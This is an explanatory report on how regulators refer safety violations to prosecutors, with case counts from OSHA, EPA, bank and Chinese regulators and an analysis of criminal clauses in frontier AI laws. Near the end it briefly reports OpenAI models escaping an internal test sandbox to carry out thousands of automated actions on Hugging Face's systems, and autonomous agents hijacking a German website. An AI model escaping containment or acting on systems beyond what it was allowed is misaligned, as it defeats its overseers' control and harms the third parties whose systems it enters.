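# How safety regulators hand AI violations to prosecutors, and where cases get lost

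## What a criminal referral is and which AI violations can lead to one

Governments usually leave safety rules to specialised agencies, such as those for factories, rivers or banks. These agencies inspect, order repairs and impose fines, but few of them can take anyone to a criminal court. When an inspector finds something that looks like a crime, the agency has to pass the matter to someone who can prosecute, and that step is called a criminal referral. The agency sends a file with a report of what happened, the supporting documents and witness statements, and a memo on which crime the facts seem to fit. Chinese law calls this step a "transfer" and requires agencies to make it. In the United States, the prosecutor can turn a referral down, which lawyers call a declination, and can also open a case without one, because of a newspaper story or a tip from an employee.

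Several governments have recently put public authorities in charge of enforcing rules on AI developers and deployers. These AI oversight bodies include the European Commission's AI Office, an office New York is creating inside its financial regulator, and the attorneys general of California and Illinois. They ordinarily use administrative tools, but they may also have a criminal backstop, meaning the possibility of prosecution, which officials reserve for the worst cases. Whether an AI oversight body has one depends first on whether the things an AI company might do wrong are crimes.

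### The stages of a case

Suppose a company tells a state office in writing that its newest model refused to help with biological weapons in every test, but the company's own records show that the model helped in some of them.

First, someone outside the company has to learn that the letter and the records disagree (detection). An employee might report it, or an official might ask for the records. Next, an official decides whether the case is a mistake that a corrected letter will fix, a violation that deserves an administrative fine, or a crime (classification). An administrative fine is a money penalty that a regulator imposes, or wins in civil court, without a criminal conviction. If the official chooses the fine, the matter usually ends there.

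If the official suspects a crime, investigators need evidence that will stand up in a criminal court. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil court, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. For most serious crimes, they must also prove what the accused knew or intended, which lawyers call *mens rea*. In the invented case, they have to show that the letter was false and that the person who signed it, or someone else whose knowledge counts as the company's, knew it was false.

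The agency then hands the case to a prosecutor (referral), which may need several signatures inside the agency. The prosecutor reads the file and decides whether the case is winnable and worth the office's time (acceptance). If so, the prosecutor makes a formal accusation (charge), and many companies negotiate at about this point. In the United States, one common outcome is a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the prosecutor files charges but drops them later if the company keeps its promises. The remaining cases go to a guilty plea or a trial, and some end in conviction.

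After detection, a case can drop out at six more points. If half the cases survived each one, about one in 64 would end in a conviction. The real fractions vary widely between fields, but because the losses compound, a regulator's referral rate (the share of its potentially criminal cases that it refers) is by itself a poor guide to how many people are convicted.

### Who investigates and who prosecutes

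Countries and agencies divide these stages up differently, and there are four common arrangements.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace safety, can get a case into criminal court only by referring it to the Justice Department, which alone can bring the charge. National Law Review's *OSH Law Primer, Part XIII* (2025) describes the process. An area director recommends prosecution to a regional director. If the regional director agrees, the file goes to a lawyer at the Labor Department, who checks the facts and the law. In sensitive matters, OSHA's head office also has a say. None of these officials is required to send the file on, so a case can stop at any stage before it reaches the Justice Department.

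OSHA also has very few crimes to refer, because its statute creates only three: warning an employer of an inspection, knowingly making a false statement in the required paperwork, and wilfully breaking a safety standard where the breach kills a worker. If the worker survives but loses both legs, the wilful breach is not a crime under the statute. A first offender whose wilful breach kills a worker faces at most six months in prison and a $10,000 fine under the statute, the same maximum as for a false entry in an injury log.

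The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also needs the Justice Department to bring charges, but it employs its own criminal investigators. Its special agents carry guns, execute search warrants and make arrests. They often work with federal prosecutors long before anybody writes a formal referral, so the evidence they collect tends to be usable in a prosecution. They can also pursue more kinds of crime. Under the Clean Water Act, a company that knowingly violates its discharge permit commits a felony, and one that does so negligently commits a misdemeanor, even if nobody fell ill.

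Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prosecutes its own cases in England and Wales, so it doesn't have to hand them to a separate prosecutor and have them accepted. In Scotland, its inspectors report to the public prosecutor, the procurator fiscal. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also makes HSE's cases easier to prove. An employer commits a crime by failing to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and the employer must prove that nothing more was practicable. HSE's lawyers do not have to show that anyone meant harm or even knew of the danger. Manslaughter is outside HSE's powers, so the police lead those investigations and the Crown Prosecution Service decides on charges.

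In the fourth arrangement, one office holds both civil and criminal powers, so no referral is needed. Some US state attorneys general have both, though in many states county prosecutors hold most of the criminal power. Florida is the current example in AI. Its Office of Statewide Prosecution, which is part of the attorney general's department, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, and on June 1 the state filed a civil suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable When AI Chatbots*. When a regulator's case and a criminal investigation run at the same time on the same facts, lawyers call them parallel proceedings.

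In California, AI developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Either office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after weighing the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. The list does not include county district attorneys, who bring most criminal cases in the state. The attorney general can also prosecute crimes, so a case could still reach a criminal prosecutor, but the act does not require anyone to refer one.

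New York's legislators wrote a slightly stronger clause. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may share reports with any government body it chooses and "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general. New York's attorney general has no general power to prosecute crimes, but under the state's Executive Law the head of a department can ask the attorney general to prosecute offences connected with that department's work. A referral from the financial regulator could therefore give the attorney general the authority to act, as well as information about the case. In Illinois, developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, so the attorney general doesn't depend on another agency to pass the reports on.

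The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the least direct route to criminal prosecution. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the broad systems behind products such as ChatGPT, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The Commission cannot prosecute anyone for breaking the AI Act, and the act's penalty chapter has no procedure for passing a file to a national prosecutor.

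### What the AI laws punish

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full Californian act. The New York State Senate publishes the final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* sets out the penalty articles of the EU AI Act.

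The United States has no comparable federal law. Two Senate bills from autumn 2025 illustrate the range of proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would keep advanced systems off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme, and the GUARD Act concerns chatbots and children. The table describes both bills as introduced.

| Law or bill | Status | Penalties | Criminal clause |
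|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, in a civil action by the attorney general | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | None |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later | Same amounts as New York | None for breaking the safety rules; a misdemeanor for retaliating against an employee who reports a violation |
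| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information to authorities | None; member states may add penalties |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Introduced September 2025 | At least $1 million a day | None |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Introduced October 2025 | Fines of up to $100,000 | Yes: knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide or violence |

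The column on the right is nearly empty because none of the three state laws makes it a crime for a developer to break its own published safety plan, hide a serious incident or misstate a catastrophic risk. Developers face civil penalties for these violations under all three laws. SB 53 uses the word "crime" in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model acting without real human supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. If catastrophic harm occurs, the developer has to file a report.

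The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. SB 53's fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is therefore less than 0.2% of that revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%. The EU's 3% fine would be $300 million for the same company.

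Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, and the act has no rule for counting them, so the total in a real case might exceed $1 million. It would take fifteen separate violations for the penalties to reach 3% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

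The only criminal clause in the state AI laws protects whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315 added a paragraph to the state's Whistleblower Act that bars employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI act. A summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50 still lists that change in the version that passed both chambers. Any violation of the Whistleblower Act is a Class A misdemeanor under *740 ILCS 174/25*, punishable by less than a year in jail. So a manager who fires an engineer for reporting an unsafe model may have committed a crime, while the executive who released the model in breach of the company's safety plan has not. The result is similar in California, where SB 53 leaves in place the state's general ban on punishing employees who report lawbreaking, and breaking that ban was already a misdemeanor.

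EU legislators deliberately left member states to set their own penalties for breaches of the AI Act. Under Article 99, these may include warnings and non-monetary measures, and some states are adding crimes. Ireland's government published a bill in June 2026 that would make it an offence to obstruct an authorised officer, someone with powers to enter, search and seize. Conviction in a higher court would carry up to five years in prison, a fine of up to €250,000, or both (Lynch and Davis, 2026, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*). The explanatory memorandum, the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), describes other offences: refusing to hand over training data or source code when the authority is entitled to it, ignoring an order to fix or withdraw a product, and giving an adjudicator information that one knew, or reasonably should have known,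 was false.

In each of these, the crime is resisting the regulator. Selling a banned AI system would bring a fine, which an adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities and the High Court confirms, but it would become a criminal offence if an officer had already prohibited the sale. This is probably a sensible design for a new regulator, because defying a written order is far easier to prove than knowledge that a system was dangerous. The bill would also let the AI authorities sign co-operation agreements with the Irish police, which would give referrals a regular channel. It would do little about the largest models, because the Commission enforces the rules on those and fines are its only penalty. Even to fine the provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

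Other legislatures have created AI crimes that target users. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who spreads deceptive AI-generated images, video or voices of a person without that person's consent, as described in Mondo Internazionale's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*. In 2025, Florida made it a felony to "willfully and knowingly" create, solicit or possess AI-generated pornography of a person who has not consented, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026). Police and prosecutors can enforce these laws without involving an AI oversight body. The laws do not apply to the company whose model made the content unless it took part in the offence.

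### The general crimes

With so little in the AI laws, the criminal backstop rests mostly on crimes that legislators wrote for everybody. Five groups matter.

False statements to government are the most promising basis for a referral. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government faces up to five years in prison. Frontier laws generate a steady flow of statements to officials, such as incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk assessments, but most go to state offices, where the federal crime ordinarily does not apply. In New York, though, knowingly filing a document that contains false information with a public office is a state misdemeanor, and a felony if the filer intends to defraud the state. A false disclosure statement under the RAISE Act brings a civil penalty of $1,000 a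 day until the developer corrects it, but the same filing could, with the right evidence, also send the person who made it to prison. All three state laws allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead of the state's own. If Washington ever creates one, developers who choose that route will be making their statements to a federal agency, and lies in them will be federal felonies.

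Obstruction covers destroying or falsifying records. The main federal provision carries up to 20 years in prison and applies when someone does this to impede a federal investigation or the proper handling of a federal agency's business. An engineer who deletes the logs of a model's behaviour because an inquiry is coming fits it well, but one who deletes them under a routine 30-day policy does not.

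Fraud requires a scheme to get money or property by deception, so the victims are more often customers or investors than the public at large. A developer that raises money by claiming to have run safety tests it never ran could be guilty of wire fraud, which also carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The misconduct that worries regulators most might never count as fraud, because a company can be reckless about a dangerous model without cheating anyone out of money.

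Computer intrusion laws punish intentional access to a computer without authorisation. They clearly cover a person who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The laws are harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into someone else's network on its own initiative, because liability depends on what a person intended.

Another group of crimes involves causing death. In the United States, these are mostly state crimes that county prosecutors handle, and negligent manslaughter usually requires something much worse than ordinary carelessness. In Britain, a company commits corporate manslaughter only if the way its senior management ran its activities was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care. In both countries, prosecutors can bring these charges only after someone has died, and they must connect the death to particular decisions inside the company.

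These crimes cover much bad conduct, but they miss the central case. A developer that promised to test a model for dangerous abilities, skipped the test to meet a release date, made no false statements about it, and caused no harm has probably committed no crime, though in California it owes up to $1 million. A factory that knowingly exceeded its discharge permit would have committed a felony even if it harmed nobody, because Congress made violating the permit a crime in itself. No legislature has yet done the same for frontier safety rules.

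### Florida's proposal

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed going further, with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reported that companies would be liable if their products "aid or abet" criminal activity. According to CBS News, the penalties would apply to firms with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings, and would include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state.

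Uthmeier's office released no full bill text and did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist (2026). That requirement would determine how much the proposal changes. American criminal law ordinarily requires an accomplice to intend to help the crime. If the bill keeps that rule, it will reach few companies that prosecutors could not already charge, since hardly any developer wants its chatbot to help plan a shooting. Without that rule, a company could be guilty because of what its product told a stranger, and a court challenge over fairness and free speech would be almost certain. The office appears to be focused on intent. Speaking about the executives behind such chatbots, the attorney general asked, "What designs? What intentionality was there?", as quoted in WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that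 contribute to crimes* (2026).

It is still a proposal. Lawmakers cannot pass it before Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027 unless Governor Ron DeSantis calls a special session.

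## How many cases reach a conviction

American workplace deaths show best where cases are lost, because reporters and regulators counted the same group of cases at several stages. From 1982 to 2002, OSHA concluded in 1,242 cases that workers had died because an employer wilfully broke a safety rule. Such a breach is a crime under OSHA's statute, so all of these cases were candidates for prosecution. David Barstow's *When Workers Die* (New York Times, 2003) found that OSHA had not sought prosecution in 93 percent of them. *Justice Dept. Drops Most Criminal OSHA Referrals* (EHS Today, 2004) added OSHA's figures on what happened to the cases the agency did refer.

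### Counting the losses

Losses can be measured by following a fixed group of cases and dividing the number left after each stage by the number left after the previous stage.

| Stage | Cases left | Share of previous stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA finds a wilful violation behind a death | 1,242 | | 100% |
| OSHA refers the case to the Justice Department | 119 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
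| The Justice Department pursues it | 51 | 43% | 4.1% |
| At least one person goes to prison | 9 | 18% | 0.7% |

The Justice Department declined 68 of the 119 referrals (57 percent), leaving the 51 in the table. The number of cases fell by a factor of ten at referral, a little over two at the prosecutors' decision, and almost six at the last stage. Overall, there was one prison case for every 138 deadly wilful violations.

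The published counts don't include a total for convictions, and a conviction doesn't always lead to prison. About 32 of the 51 cases ended in a settlement before trial with no prison time, and the Justice Department won only four convictions at trial in the whole period. If all of those settlements were guilty pleas, at least 41 cases ended in a conviction, or 3.3 percent of the total. If none were, the number could be as low as nine. The conviction rate is therefore between 0.7 and 4.1 percent, depending mostly on how many settlements were guilty pleas.

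The table also allows a rough estimate of how a change at one stage would have affected the number of prison cases. If prosecutors had accepted all 119 referrals and the same share of accepted cases had ended in prison, there would have been 21 prison cases instead of nine. If OSHA had referred all 1,242 cases and prosecutors had treated them like the 119, there would have been about 94. The second estimate is too high, since OSHA presumably referred its strongest cases and prosecutors would have turned down more of the weaker ones. Still, more than nine-tenths of the cases that dropped out did so before a prosecutor had read the file.

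### Conflicting counts

Sources disagree on how many of the 1,242 cases OSHA referred to prosecutors. OSHA reported 119 referrals, while the Times's 93 percent implies about 87. *Open season on OSHA*, in the trade magazine ISHN, put the referral rate at 3.9 percent, or about 48 cases. That is close to the number of cases the Justice Department pursued, which the magazine may have confused with referrals. The 119 is the best of the three figures because OSHA reported it as a count rather than a percentage.

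The number of prison cases varies too. PBS Frontline's *Criminal Prosecutions of Workplace Fatalities* found 151 referrals in OSHA's first 32 years. Prosecutors declined two-thirds of them, and eight led to prison. ISHN's *AFL-CIO takes aim at OSHA* reported a union count of 16 convictions with jail time since 1982. Part of the gap is probably because one source counted people and the other counted cases, since Frontline's eight cases sent eleven people to jail.

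Frontline described all eight cases, and in only five did anyone go to jail for the safety violation itself. One of the five involved Robert Swing, who owned a tank-cleaning company in Georgia. OSHA had warned him to buy rescue equipment, but he hadn't, and an employee who entered a tank alone died from the fumes. Swing got six months. In the other three, the jail terms were for offering an OSHA official a bribe or lying to investigators. An Illinois plumbing contractor, for example, forged documents after a trench collapse buried a worker.

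Everyone jailed for a safety violation owned the small business that committed it. After a worker fell to his death from a roof in Ohio, the steel company pleaded guilty to the wilful violation, while its safety director, a regional manager and a foreman went to prison for false statements. This pattern follows from the statute, under which only an "employer" can commit the wilful-death crime but anyone can commit the false-statement crime. If the table counted only cases in which someone was jailed for unsafe work, its last line would fall from nine cases to five or six, or less than half a percent.

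### The count since 2002

No one has published a stage-by-stage count of cases for the years after 2002, so figures for those years have to come from separate totals that measure different things.

| Period | Referrals | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–2002 | 119 (about 6 a year) | Deaths from wilful violations |
| 2008–2013 | 66 (11 a year) | Wilful deaths, obstruction, fraud, and help to state and local prosecutors |
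| 2014 | 27 | Worker-death cases that the Labor Department referred or assisted |
| 2017–2018 | 30 (15 a year) | Cases that the Labor Department referred |
| Since January 2025 | 0 | Violations of OSHA's statute |

OSHA counted 14 referrals in 2008, 12 in 2009, 14 in 2010, 10 in 2011, 13 in 2012 and three in 2013. The count is titled "Referrals or Significant Aid to Prosecutors" and includes matters such as fake safety-training cards, so referrals for deaths rose less from the earlier period than the totals did, and may not have risen at all. Safety News Alert reported that the 27 cases in fiscal 2014 were a record. More than 4,000 workers died that year.

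The yearly report *Death on the Job*, published by the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, includes a running total of prosecutions under OSHA's statute since 1970. The total was 88 after fiscal 2014, 110 in the 2021 edition, and 137 in the edition that used 2023 data. It is 144 in the newest edition, published in April 2026, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. That is 56 more prosecutions in about eleven years, or five a year, compared with two a year before 2014.

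*10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S.*, from ASSP, a professional society for safety specialists, describes the 137 cases as "referred for prosecution", while the safety blogger Barab describes them as "criminally prosecuted". Barab must be right, because OSHA had already referred 151 cases by 2003. The Washington Legal Foundation (2016), a pro-business legal group, put the total at fewer than 80 when the unions had already counted 88. The two totals may differ because the Labor Department's records for the early years are incomplete.

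The same 2026 report found that the current administration has made no criminal referrals for violations of OSHA's statute. At the earlier rate of about six a year, the chance of going fifteen months without one would be less than one in a thousand, so the drop almost certainly reflects a change in policy or staffing. OSHA still had many deaths to investigate, opening 909 fatality and catastrophe inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 863 the year before. However, the agency's recent summaries leave out criminal referrals, so the figure of zero depends on a claim by a federation that strongly opposes the administration's labour policy.

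OSHA's column also leaves out some prosecutions over worker deaths. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, prosecutors used environmental law. In December 2015, the Justice Department made that approach official by moving worker-safety cases to its Environmental Crimes Section, partly because environmental crimes are often felonies and easier to prove. County prosecutors also bring cases under state law. The Manhattan district attorney won a manslaughter conviction against the contractor Harco Construction over the 2015 death of a young worker in a trench. No complete tally of these state cases exists.

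### The environmental record

The EPA's criminal programme is much larger than OSHA's. In fiscal 2014 the EPA opened 271 criminal cases, prosecutors charged 187 people, and judges imposed 155 years of jail time, according to Safety News Alert's report on that year's union study. By then, prosecutions under OSHA's statute had led to 100 months of jail time in total. In fiscal 2018 the EPA opened only 129 cases, and 105 defendants were charged. The number of cases opened rose to 199 in 2023, according to ASSP, and the agency reported 121 defendants charged in fiscal 2024.

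Dividing one of these numbers by another would be a mistake, because the people prosecutors charge in a given year mostly come from investigations that began earlier, and one investigation may lead to several defendants or none. The totals also leave out violations that might have been crimes but that the EPA settled with administrative fines, so they don't show what share of possible crimes was prosecuted. Still, the EPA, which has felonies to enforce and its own criminal investigators, opens more criminal cases in a year than OSHA's statute has produced prosecutions in more than half a century.

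ASSP also reported that prosecutors charged an individual, and not just a company, in 74 percent of the EPA's criminal cases in 2023, and that all those prosecutions ended in conviction. A 100 percent conviction rate usually means that prosecutors screened out the doubtful cases earlier, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether the programme was too cautious.

### The bank regulators

The usual example of a regulator that did refer cases comes from the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. More than a thousand American savings banks, known as thrifts, failed, many of them after their owners had looted them. William Black, a senior thrift regulator at the time, has often said that the agency made more than 30,000 criminal referrals and that these led to more than 1,000 felony convictions in major cases. The New York Times reported far fewer referrals in April 2011, saying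 that special task forces had referred 1,100 cases and that more than 800 bank officials had gone to jail.

The numbers of convictions are similar, but the referral counts differ by a factor of 27, most likely because Black counted forms and the Times counted cases that investigators had already selected and built. Thrifts had to fill in a criminal referral form whenever they suspected a crime, and several forms might concern the same person or a teller who stole a few hundred dollars. About 3 percent of referrals ended in a major conviction by Black's figures, while the Times's figures show about 73 jailed officials for every 100 cases. Both numbers could be accurate. The Times's 1,100 cases are the fairer comparison with OSHA's 119 referrals, each of which passed through several layers of review.

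According to Justice Department data compiled at Syracuse University and cited in the same Times article, bank regulators referred 1,837 cases in 1995, 75 in 2006, and an average of 72 a year over the next four years, which included the worst of the financial crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the successor to Black's agency, had referred no cases since 2000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had referred three in a decade.

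Some of that fall comes from a change in paperwork. In 1996 the government replaced the old referral forms with suspicious activity reports, which banks send to the Treasury and the FBI can read. By fiscal 2008, the FBI was receiving more than 60,000 of these reports a year about mortgage fraud. Counting each one as a referral would make the years around the crisis look like a record for enforcement.

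But lenders write these reports mainly about borrowers, brokers and junior staff. A bank's managers are unlikely to report themselves, so their crimes need an outside regulator. For those crimes, the drop to 72 referrals a year is real and important. Press accounts usually name one senior Wall Street banker who went to prison over the crisis, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse.

### Transfers in China

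A 2001 State Council regulation in China requires agencies to transfer suspected crimes to the police. But Yan and Sun (2013) found in *Transfer or not Transfer* that only a few of the country's serious pollution incidents each year became criminal cases. They argued that this was mainly because environmental agencies often refused to refer the incidents to the police.

In the same year, China's highest court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, issued a joint interpretation that made the crime of pollution much easier to identify. It replaced a vague test of serious harm with concrete thresholds, such as illegally dumping three tonnes of hazardous waste. Transfers then rose, reaching roughly 1,700 in 2015 and 2,700 in 2017, according to the environment ministry's published totals.

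Administrative fines rose faster than transfers, from about 97,000 penalty decisions by environmental agencies in 2015 to about 233,000 in 2017. Transfers per hundred penalties therefore fell from 1.7 to 1.2, even though the number of transfers grew by more than half. The rate more likely fell because a campaign of mass inspections in 2017 caught many small polluters who had committed no crime than because agencies were letting criminals off with fines.

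Transfers to the police are much more common in securities enforcement. The China Securities Regulatory Commission reported 592 penalty decisions in 2024 and 178 transfers of suspected crimes and leads to the police, or 30 transfers per hundred penalties. The commission handles a few hundred large cases a year, many of them involving insider trading or faked accounts, which are crimes once the sums are big enough. A pollution bureau spends much of its time on workshops without a permit. The difference between the commission's rate of 30 and the pollution bureaus' 1.2 reflects the kind of violation each agency meets more than its willingness to call the police.

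### A crime that begins with an order

One Chinese offence is particularly relevant to AI because it covers companies that run online services. Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law, in force since November 2015, punishes a network service provider that fails in its legal duties to keep its network secure and control illegal content. It applies only if a regulator has ordered the provider to correct the failure, the provider has refused, and the refusal has led to a serious result. The article's examples of serious results are the mass spread of illegal information, a damaging leak of users' data and the loss of evidence in a criminal case. The maximum sentence is three years, and courts can punish both the company and the managers responsible.

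The offence resembles the crimes of defying a regulator in Ireland's AI bill. A 2019 interpretation by the top court and the procuratorate explains how to prove the refusal. The order must be in writing, and a court must consider whether it had a legal basis, whether its demands and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to comply. The interpretation also sets thresholds for harm, such as a leak of 500 items of sensitive data like location records or the content of messages.

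Prosecutors have hardly used this offense. Chinese scholars who searched published judgments found only a handful of convictions in its first years. The best-known defendant, identified in court records only as Hu, sold software that let people in China reach blocked foreign websites and continued after the police ordered a stop. In 2018 a Shanghai court gave Hu a suspended sentence of six months' detention and a fine of 30,000 yuan, then about $4,500.

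The same package of amendments created another offence, helping with other people's online crimes, which requires no order from a regulator. Prosecutors charged almost 130,000 people with it in 2021, many of them for lending a bank card or phone card to fraudsters. Prosecutors may use Article 286-1 far less because they have to prove a duty, a breach, an order, a refusal and a serious result. Or Chinese internet companies may almost always obey a written order, because the regulator could take their app down the same week. In that case, the offence may be working as intended with very few defendants. The number of orders issued and the number ignored would settle the question, but the court statistics cover only cases that reach court.

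China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply the country's existing network and data laws to chatbot providers and leave open the possibility of criminal liability. A chatbot company that ignored an order to stop its product from producing illegal content could therefore be charged under Article 286-1 if the results were serious enough.

### What a referral rate can and cannot show

The main weakness of most of these rates is the denominator, because an OSHA inspector needs much less proof to call a violation wilful than a prosecutor needs to convict. According to the defence lawyer Eric Conn's paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, prosecutors must prove that the employer knew the condition was both dangerous and illegal. They must also prove that the violation caused the death. Breaching OSHA's general duty to keep a workplace free of known hazards is not enough, because the crime requires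 breaching a specific standard.

Many of the 1,242 cases must have failed one of these tests. If only half were provable crimes, and all 119 referrals came from that half, OSHA referred 19 percent of the provable cases, compared with 9.6 percent of all cases. If only a quarter were provable, and all the referrals came from that quarter, the rate would be 38 percent. Finding the true rate would take a lawyer's review of each file. The Times reported that OSHA did not refer some cases even though administrative judges had found abundant proof of wilful wrongdoing, so weak evidence can't explain all the missing referrals.

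An agency can also raise its referral rate, in principle to 100 percent, by relabelling difficult cases so that they drop out of the total. The Times found that since 1990 OSHA had downgraded 202 fatality cases from "wilful" to "unclassified", a label that almost rules out prosecution. If the 1,242 cases exclude these, adding them back would lower the referral rate from 9.6 to 8.2 percent.

Something similar may be happening now. Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller (2026), in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, cited a letter in which six Democratic senators reported that citations for wilful violations fell by 42 percent between April–September 2024 and the same months of 2025. Fewer wilful citations mean fewer cases that could be referred to prosecutors, whether or not employers committed fewer violations. The letter's inspection totals are too high to cover only federal inspections,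 so the 42 percent probably includes citations by state agencies.

Rates from different fields are rarely comparable, even when they seem to measure the same thing. In 2012 OSHA found 78,723 violations of all kinds and made 13 referrals, about one for every 6,000 violations. Chinese environmental agencies made about one transfer for every 85 penalties in 2017. The two are hard to compare because a single inspection can produce a dozen OSHA violations, and most OSHA violations could not be crimes because nobody died.

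We can't tell from a low number of referrals alone whether the threat of prison deters crime. There would be no referrals if the threat worked perfectly, but there might also be none if nobody took it seriously. The number of repeat offenders helps to distinguish these cases. The Times found at least 70 employers that avoided prosecution after a deadly wilful violation and then wilfully broke safety rules again, with scores of further deaths, so the threat did not deter them.

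Another problem is that a new AI oversight body will have very few cases. If it finds three possible crimes in its first two years and refers none to prosecutors, critics will report a referral rate of zero. But an office that refers half of such cases would still have a one-in-eight chance of referring none of the first three. With numbers this small, the reasons written in each file are better evidence than the rate. They can show whether the facts fell short of a crime, the evidence was too thin, or an official preferred a fine.

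## Finding violations

Each of the 1,242 wilful violations in OSHA's count involved a worker's death, which is hard to hide. An AI developer that skips a promised safety test may leave no evidence except logs on its own servers. If nobody outside the company finds out, the violation won't be counted, and even a regulator that refers every suspected crime it knows about will miss it.

### How regulators usually find out

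Routine inspection works best for physical violations that stay put, such as a missing guard rail. It works badly when the firm knows the inspector is coming. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, guards at the gate radioed a warning whenever federal inspectors arrived, and managers noted hazards in an internal book that they left out of the official one. The law required four full inspections a year, but the mine exploded in April 2010, killing 29 people. The usual test for this problem is to compare surprise visits with announced ones. If surprise visits find far more violations, the announced visits don't show how the firm normally operates.

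Mandatory reports cover events that inspectors would not otherwise see. Since 2015, American employers have had 24 hours to tell OSHA about an amputation, a lost eye or a worker's admission to hospital. OSHA received 10,388 such reports in the first year and estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half or more of all cases. It could make that estimate because injured workers also file insurance claims, which provide a second count that doesn't exist for AI incidents.

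Auditors check whether a company's records agree with each other and with its stated procedures, so they tend to miss fraud by the people who supply the records. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before refusing to sign its accounts in June 2020, when €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine banks turned out not to exist. The Financial Times had been publishing evidence of false accounting since early 2019. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by filing a criminal complaint with prosecutors against two of the newspaper's journalists.

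Whistleblowers are the best source on what managers knew, which prosecutors usually have to prove. They are scarce because speaking up can end a career. A tip also does little good if the official who reads it doesn't understand it. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm, repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were impossible. The commission's inspector general later found that staff had never taken the basic step of asking an outside party whether Madoff's trades existed.

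Victims quickly notice specific harm to themselves, but they often can't tell who caused it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, detected an intruder that had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems, and shut it out. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from an internal test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Frontier safety laws mostly cover risks that haven't yet hurt anyone, so there is no victim to notice them.

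Journalists and outside researchers can check whether a company's public claims are true. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. In AI, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described a Reuters investigation that tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May 2026 in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, worked only from documents. It alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Public documents can show that a report is missing, but they seldom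 show that a published report is false.

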